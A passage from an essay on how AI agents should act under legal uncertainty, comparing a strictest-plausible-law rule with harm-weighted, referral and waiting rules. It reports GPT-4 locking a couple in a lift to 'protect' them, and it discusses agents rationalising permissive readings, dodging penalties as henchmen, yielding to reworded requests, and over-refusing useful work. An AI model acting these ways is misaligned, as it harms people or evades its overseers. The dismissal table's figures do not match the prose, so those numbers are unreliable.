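Counting only laws made by democracies would resolve the case of the letter from Toronto, but the agent would need a list of democracies, and respectable lists disagree. In recent years, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden has classified India as an "electoral autocracy", the American organisation Freedom House has rated it "Partly Free" and the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a "flawed democracy". Whoever chose the list would therefore decide whether agents should count India's laws, which govern more than a billion people.

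Authoritarian governments also make plenty of sensible laws. An agent that helps a pharmacist in Vietnam should follow Vietnam's rules on dangerous drug combinations, even though Vietnam has only one legal party. Filtering out laws by the type of government that made them would exclude those rules along with the censorship laws.

Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of judging the law instead. They think a well-aligned AI system clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they mention international human rights as a possible standard for less obvious cases. Judging laws this way would keep the Vietnamese drug rules and probably exclude Hong Kong's Article 38. They also warn that an agent that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. Human rights standards are easiest to apply to the worst laws, and democracies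 disagree about many of the others.

Even a perfect list of democracies wouldn't solve the self-government problem. In December 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, Denmark made it a crime to treat important religious texts improperly in public. Denmark is as democratic as any country, but it has only about six million people. In the United States, the Constitution generally protects an artist who burns her own copy of a holy book in protest. If AI agents everywhere followed the Danish law, they would refuse to help her in Chicago because of a decision by the Danish parliament.

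Applying Danish law only to what happens in Denmark would fix that. The agent could then obey strict rules where they apply without imposing them on the artist in Chicago. But it would first have to decide which place's law governs the act, much as the New York court did with the crash in Ontario, so it would no longer be following the strictest law of all the places on its list.

Neither fix would have helped Telekom or the email provider. In each case, the governments on both sides were democratic, and each had a serious claim to regulate the company, which did business in both places.

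## Could a narrower rule keep the protection at lower cost?

Unlike Telekom Deutschland's lawyers, an agent following the strictest-plausible rule can't consider which of two breaches would do less damage. A narrower rule could let it weigh the odds, the harm or both.

No single narrower rule is enough, but combining two would probably keep most of the protection and block much less of the agent's useful work. The agent would weight the chance that an action is illegal by the harm it could cause, and would leave a short list of decisions to a person regardless of that chance.

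### Do what a court would probably allow

The simplest alternative is for the agent to predict how a court would rule if somebody challenged the action today, and to go ahead if the court would probably allow it. The agent then follows the most likely reading of each law and ignores bills and forecasts of new laws.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1897 that a legal duty is just a prediction of what courts will do. Legal philosophers have criticised this as an account of what law is. O'Keefe and colleagues think that people who are unsure of the law may still be justified in acting on such predictions, because courts have the authority to settle a dispute and an agent reasoning privately does not. In predicting a ruling, the agent couldn't count on its own misconduct, such as frightening jurors or lying under oath.

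The method works badly inside government, where many questions never reach a court. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office tells a government AI agent that a search is lawful, and the agent predicts a court would disagree, somebody has to decide which view the agent follows. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring agents to refuse in such cases would intrude on the president's powers.

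For private users, the method would protect the rights people already have and let legislatures decide when new ones start. Its main weakness is its 50% cut-off. In the German dismissal example, an agent that considers only which side is more likely to win would let a manager sign the list without looking at it, despite a 40% chance that the strict reading was right and all of those dismissals were unlawful.

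### Weigh the odds by the harm

An agent can take that 40% seriously by multiplying it by the harm a breach would do. Suppose the employer again wants to dismiss its lowest-ranked workers, and there is a 10% chance that current law, read strictly, requires a person to examine each case. The agent could handle the whole process itself, rank the workers but leave managers to examine each case and sign off, or refuse the task.

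The values below are invented and count the workers' interests as well as the employer's. If the strict reading is wrong, full automation is worth 10, human sign-off 8 and refusal 0. If it is right, full automation is worth -50, because the employer has dismissed workers without the hearing they were owed. Sign-off is worth -5, because a few managers will have signed too quickly, and refusal is still worth 0.

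| Option | Strict reading wrong | Strict reading right | Expected value at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 10 | −40 | 5 | 43 |
| Human sign-off | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Sign-off has the highest expected value, and would at any probability above about 4.4%. It also suits people who distrust the 10% figure and want either the best worst case or the least regret. Its worst result is 3, compared with 0 for refusing and −40 for automating. Regret is the gap between the result an employer gets and the best it could have got, and it is at most 2 for sign-off, 10 for refusing and 43 for automating.

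These results depend on sign-off being fairly safe. If the loss from sign-off were above 8 instead of 5, refusal would have the best worst case. If it were above 18, refusal would also have the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a legislator introduces a bill to ban software rankings in dismissals altogether, and it has a 6% chance of passing. New statutes seldom apply to past dismissals, so the bill changes none of the values in the table. But an agent following the strictest-plausible rule with a 5% threshold has to refuse, because sign-off still uses a ranking.

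Caution about outcomes is easy to confuse with caution about legality, but in the example they lead to different choices. Someone who wants to avoid disasters chooses sign-off, while someone who wants the smallest chance of breaking any rule chooses refusal, even though refusal is worse than sign-off whether or not the strict reading is right. The strictest-plausible rule is designed only to avoid illegality. People who worry about losing control of their institutions are worried about an outcome, so they need an agent that is cautious about outcomes.

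An agent that weighs the odds can go badly wrong if it counts penalties instead of harm. Suppose the losses in the table were only fines and damages, and only one breach in ten came to court. Full automation would then be worth 9.5 and sign-off about 7.95, so the agent would automate, as an AI henchman would. To avoid this, the agent has to ignore its chances of getting away with a breach.

### How American tax law grades doubt

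Tax advisers already work under a rule of this kind. When an American taxpayer underpays by a substantial amount, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can add a 20% penalty. Under the regulation as it stood in August 2026 (eCFR, *Substantial understatement of income tax*), the taxpayer generally escapes the penalty on any position that had "substantial authority". This means that the statutes, cases and rulings in its favour carry substantial weight compared with those against it. The taxpayer's own belief doesn't matter, and neither does the chance that the IRS will never look at the return.

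The standard sits on a scale of confidence levels. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains how the scale applies to professionals who prepare returns. They can be penalized $1,000 or half their fee, whichever is greater, for taking an unreasonable position. Only the 50% mark in the table is official, and the other percentages are rough figures from *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, an article by the law firm Wood LLP.

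| Level of confidence | Rough chance of winning | What a preparer can do without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% | Leave the position off the return |
| Reasonable basis | About one in three | Take the position and disclose it |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Take it without special disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Take it even if it involves a tax shelter |

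An agent with a 5% threshold would need more than 95% confidence before it took any of these positions. Tax law requires much less, and it sensibly sets a higher standard for tax shelters, which people often abuse, and a lower one when the taxpayer discloses the doubt. An agent could similarly act on a strong legal position, act on a weaker one only if it tells the people affected, and require better than even odds of being right for work that often hides wrongdoing.

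Proposed regulations also get a little weight. The list of authorities includes them because they show how the Treasury reads a statute already in force, but it doesn't include bills.

The comparison has limits, since tax mistakes are unusually easy to repair. The taxpayer can pay what it owes with interest. Substantial authority would be too low a standard for letting a weapon fire at a truck, because a mistaken strike can't be undone.

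Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) turns this practice into a theory. Calfee and Craswell's railway model depends on knowing the socially best level of risk, which nobody knows for much of tax law. Raskolnikov instead treats compliance as a matter of degree. The more likely an authority is to uphold what somebody did, the more fully they complied.

In his model, a company chooses how much effort *x* to put into complying. Effort costs *C(x)*, and it raises the chance *F(x)* that the company keeps some benefit *b*. The company's expected gain is:

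*G(x)* = *bF(x)* − *C(x)*

One of his examples is a company that gets a $100 million benefit if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets to a buyer. Its lawyers' best guess is that this means 60%, and they are almost certain the threshold is between 40% and 80%. Under one set of costs, the company does best by transferring about 80%, because it is then very likely to get the benefit, and transferring the rest would cost more than the extra safety is worth.

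People take these degrees of confidence seriously. In 2016, a Delaware court let the pipeline company Energy Transfer withdraw from a $33 billion merger because its law firm had reasonably refused to give a "should" opinion, one of the higher grades on the lawyers' scale. Raskolnikov finds that regulators also prefer stronger positions to weaker ones but don't demand certainty.

Raskolnikov also shows what would happen if courts raised each penalty to make up for legal uncertainty. A position with a 10% chance of being illegal would carry ten times the usual penalty if it failed, and a position with a 1% chance would carry a hundred times. A company would then expect to pay the same amount however careful it was. The vague standard would have become a ban, and Raskolnikov points out that lawmakers who wanted a ban could have written one. An agent that follows the strictest reading of every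 vague law makes nearly the same mistake.

The main weakness of weighing is that somebody has to estimate the numbers. It is hard to estimate the probability that an action is illegal, and harder to estimate harms that build up slowly across a whole society, which an agent may well count as zero.

### Be strict about a few steps

A narrower rule would apply the 5% threshold only to steps that are hard to reverse and also move authority away from people. Before such a step, the agent asks whether the people affected could restore the old arrangement within, say, a year. It also asks whether the step would transfer a decision from an accountable person to software or to someone who can't be held accountable. If the step meets both conditions and any plausible law forbids it, the agent stops. Otherwise, it weighs the probabilities as usual.

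Under the narrower rule, an agent working for the city with the disability claims could sort the claims and draft decisions. If a serious bill would require human appeals, the agent would refuse to close the appeals office and to dismiss the last people who knew how to run it. The warehouse workers would get help with their whole strike, because a strike doesn't take authority away from people. The narrower rule fits the argument for option value, which applies only when a loss is permanent.

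The rule is aimed directly at gradual disempowerment, but it would miss losses that build up from many reversible steps, as when firms stop hiring junior accountants. Developers could partly fix this because they can see totals that an individual agent can't. If a developer noticed that a third of its customers had dropped human review within six months, it could tell legislators or slow the change down. But a private company would then be deciding how fast society may change.

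The agent can also stop only when a law might plausibly forbid the action, so the hospital that hands its discharge summaries to software would still go ahead. A designer could remove that condition and tell agents to block dangerous shifts of authority even if no law might forbid them. The agent would then follow its own view of what society should become, which OpenAI says it doesn't want.

### Ask when the law is unclear

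*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when a model interprets an unclear rule by itself. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which put protecting people from harm above obeying them. A passenger had told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It let them out later, after concluding that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

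A phone call to the building's manager would have been better. But an agent will only ask for help if it notices that the rule is unclear, and He and colleagues have a way to measure this. They show the same rule and the same facts to a panel of "reasonable interpreters", who must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical support for their method and reason consistently. If a share *P(y)* of the panel reaches the verdict *y*, the amount of disagreement is the entropy:

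*D* = −Σ *P(y)* log₂ *P(y)*

With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. On a panel of twelve, *D* is about 0.41 with one dissenter and about 0.92 with four.

In the main experiment, five open-weight models acted as the panel and judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including one that asks for "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. All five models tended to read rules broadly, to a degree that varied by rule.

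The models agreed more when He and colleagues gave them all the same method of interpretation, such as reading the text narrowly. The researchers tested twelve methods, most of them adapted from traditional rules for reading statutes, on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The methods that helped varied by rule.

Rewording the rules helped even more. In this second experiment, one model played twelve interpreters, each using a different method, while another model proposed clearer wording. Average disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 for a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" and from 0.345 to 0.096 for a rule on privacy and property. Most of the seven people who checked the best revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer might see one in the rule on torture and slavery. The original told the model to "discourage and oppose" them, while the new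 version only told it not to promote or condone them, so a duty to act had become a prohibition.

He and colleagues use disagreement to improve rules, and they tested principles for chatbots, not statutes. But an agent could also use disagreement to decide when to ask a person. Suppose the agent asks twelve interpreters about the manager who signs a list of dismissals without looking, and five say that this breaks the law. Their disagreement, *D*, is about 0.98, so the agent stops and asks the company's lawyer. If the panel's split is any guide to the odds, even one objector in twelve would imply about an 8% chance that the act is illegal, which could be enough to block it under the strictest-plausible rule.

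Asking people what unclear rules mean protects their authority to decide, which agents might otherwise take over without anybody noticing. It also takes their time. If an agency's agents handle 1,000 cases a day and refer a fifth of them for review, at 15 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours a day. Tired reviewers will start approving everything. A more basic weakness is that the measure shows how much the interpreters disagree but not how much depends on the answer. Five models with similar training may also agree on the same mistake.

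### Rulings and sandboxes

An agent's principal is often the wrong person to ask, since the employer who wants the dismissals will probably say they are legal. A regulator has less to gain from that answer, and some regulators already give advice before anyone acts.

An American taxpayer can ask the IRS for a written ruling on a planned transaction. According to the eCFR, a favourable ruling counts as substantial authority for that taxpayer. It stops counting if the taxpayer left out or misstated an important fact, if the IRS withdraws it, or if a new statute, a final regulation or a Supreme Court decision changes the answer. A bill has no such effect until it passes. An AI agent could rely on a ruling in the same way, and check now and then that it was still valid.

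Rulings also make the law clearer, which improves compliance more than one might expect. Raskolnikov reran some of Calfee and Craswell's simulations and recorded how likely a court was to uphold the position a self-interested party chose. The chance was about 50% when the law was very uncertain and rose to nearly 100% as the law became clearer.

But a ruling can cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees and take months, which doesn't help somebody who has to answer an eviction notice by Friday. Regulators would need to offer a much faster service for agents, perhaps with AI systems drafting the answers and officials approving them.

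A regulatory sandbox suits questions that only a trial can answer. The regulator lets a few companies test a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

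A labour regulator might let ten employers use software rankings for a year, on condition that managers also assess every worker independently. It could then compare the results, giving the legislature some evidence before it votes. Sandboxes like this are small, though, and tend to favour companies that can afford to apply. The regulator may also come to see the companies it supervises as partners, and the workers in the trial may have had no say in joining it.

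### Wait, but only for a while

Under the last alternative, agents hold back for a limited time while a legislature considers a bill. The wait might begin when a committee advertises a hearing. It would cover only acts that would defeat the bill's purpose, and it would end after six months or when the bill fails, whichever comes first.

The narrower rule would stop people from rushing to take hard-to-reverse steps before a vote, and unlike the strictest-plausible rule, it couldn't last indefinitely. Its main features come from existing zoning freezes and treaty duties.

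The narrower rule might have achieved little in California. If agents had stopped firing workers there on their own when both houses passed SB 7 in September 2025, they would have started again after the veto in October. Even a full six-month wait would have ended in March 2026, more than 15 months before California's eventual ban takes effect. A longer wait would have covered the gap, but nobody could have known in 2025 how long it needed to be.

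The insurance chair who wants to protect local brokers could also still exploit the rule by advertising a hearing every six months. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the activity rather than to each bill. Agents would stop comparing insurance policies once, for up to six months, and would not stop again without a vote. That would give a determined legislator only six months, but a weak first bill would use up the protection that a serious one needed later.

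### One case under all six rules

The rules give different results when applied to the same facts. Suppose the employer asks for full automation, there is a 10% chance that current law requires a person to examine each case, and the bill against rankings is new and has a 6% chance of passing.

| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Predict the court | Dismisses the workers itself, since a court would probably allow it |
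| Weigh the odds by the harm | Ranks the workers and leaves each decision to a manager |
| Be strict about hard-to-reverse shifts of authority | Leaves each decision to a manager, if losing a job counts as hard to reverse |
| Ask when the law is unclear | Dismisses the workers itself, because only about one interpreter in ten would object |
| Wait for a fixed period | Dismisses the workers itself, because no committee has advertised a hearing |
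| Strictest plausible | Refuses to rank anyone |

Three of the five alternatives leave the decision about the workers to the software. Each depends on some sign of legal doubt, and a 10% chance isn't enough to trigger any of them. The other two send the case to a manager because they account for the harm to the workers if the unlikely reading is right. Prediction, referral and waiting therefore work better as additions to a harm-based rule than as replacements for one.

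### The case for a rule that nobody can argue with

A defender of the strictest-plausible rule can reasonably reply that every alternative requires the agent to use judgement, and that people who want something badly are good at changing other people's judgement.

The dismissal table is easy to manipulate. Full automation ranks below sign-off because a breach would mean a loss of 50. If the employer persuades the agent that the workers will find new jobs quickly and the loss would really be 20, full automation is worth 8 and ranks above sign-off. The employer could do this with a few optimistic sentences about the local job market, without telling an obvious lie.

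The same thing happens to human advisers. Raskolnikov describes how clients press their lawyers to accept a little less effort each time, because effort is expensive. Without a regulator to push back, lawyers gradually come to read a vague standard as more forgiving. Agents could give way much faster. If an agent wrongly approves 3% of illegal requests and each attempt is independent, a user who rewords the same request 30 times has about a 60% chance of getting it through.

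An agent can also reach a permissive reading of the law through its own reasoning. Because developers train agents to complete tasks, an agent may settle on whichever reading lets it finish. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this kind of rationalisation.

Simple rules are easier to check. To audit the strict rule, an inspector checks the list of counted requirements for any that forbade what the agent did. To audit a weighing agent, the inspector has to work out what probabilities and harms it assumed, then decide whether a sensible agent could have assumed them. With millions of decisions a day, auditing may be practical only under the strict rule.

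This is the best argument for the strictest-plausible rule, and it would be very strong if the rule were as simple as it sounds.

### Somebody still has to say what is plausible

The strict rule moves all the judgement into deciding which requirements count, and that question is at least as easy to argue about. A user who wants the agent to ignore a strict reading can argue that it is too unlikely to count, with a 4% chance of being right rather than 6%, instead of having to show that the harm would be small. Hardly anyone can tell those probabilities apart, and an agent biased toward finishing the job will tend to agree with the user.

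A sharp threshold also gives people more reason to argue over the probability. If the bill against rankings has a 5.1% chance of passing, the agent refuses and the employer gets nothing, while at 4.9% the agent ignores the bill and provides the ranking. The weighing agent also switches, from sign-off to full automation, when the probability falls below about 4.4%. But the two options are worth almost the same at that point, so little is lost if the agent ends up slightly on the wrong side.

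A public body could publish an official list of every legal requirement that counts as plausible, so that agents and users wouldn't have to decide for themselves. This would make the rule easy to audit. But the list would amount to a second legal code, containing unpassed bills and rejected interpretations, and lobbyists would want to influence it. The public body would need to hold hearings, give reasons and consider appeals, so unelected officials would end up doing most of a legislature's work.

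An official list would be better if it named acts rather than possible laws. For example, the rule "No agent dismisses anyone until a named manager has examined the case" is as short as the strictest-plausible rule and much easier to apply, because nobody has to predict the law. An inspector can check the log for the manager's name and for signs of a cursory review, such as 200 cases examined in an hour.

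In 2004, Congress imposed harsh tax treatment on companies that moved offshore unless they had "substantial business activities" in their new home country. As Raskolnikov recounts, the Treasury and the IRS first tried a test with many factors, a safe harbour and examples, and then one with many factors and no examples. After ten years they settled on a threshold of 25% of the company's staff, pay, assets and income. A company can't easily argue with that threshold, even though it is far from the strictest plausible meaning of "substantial".
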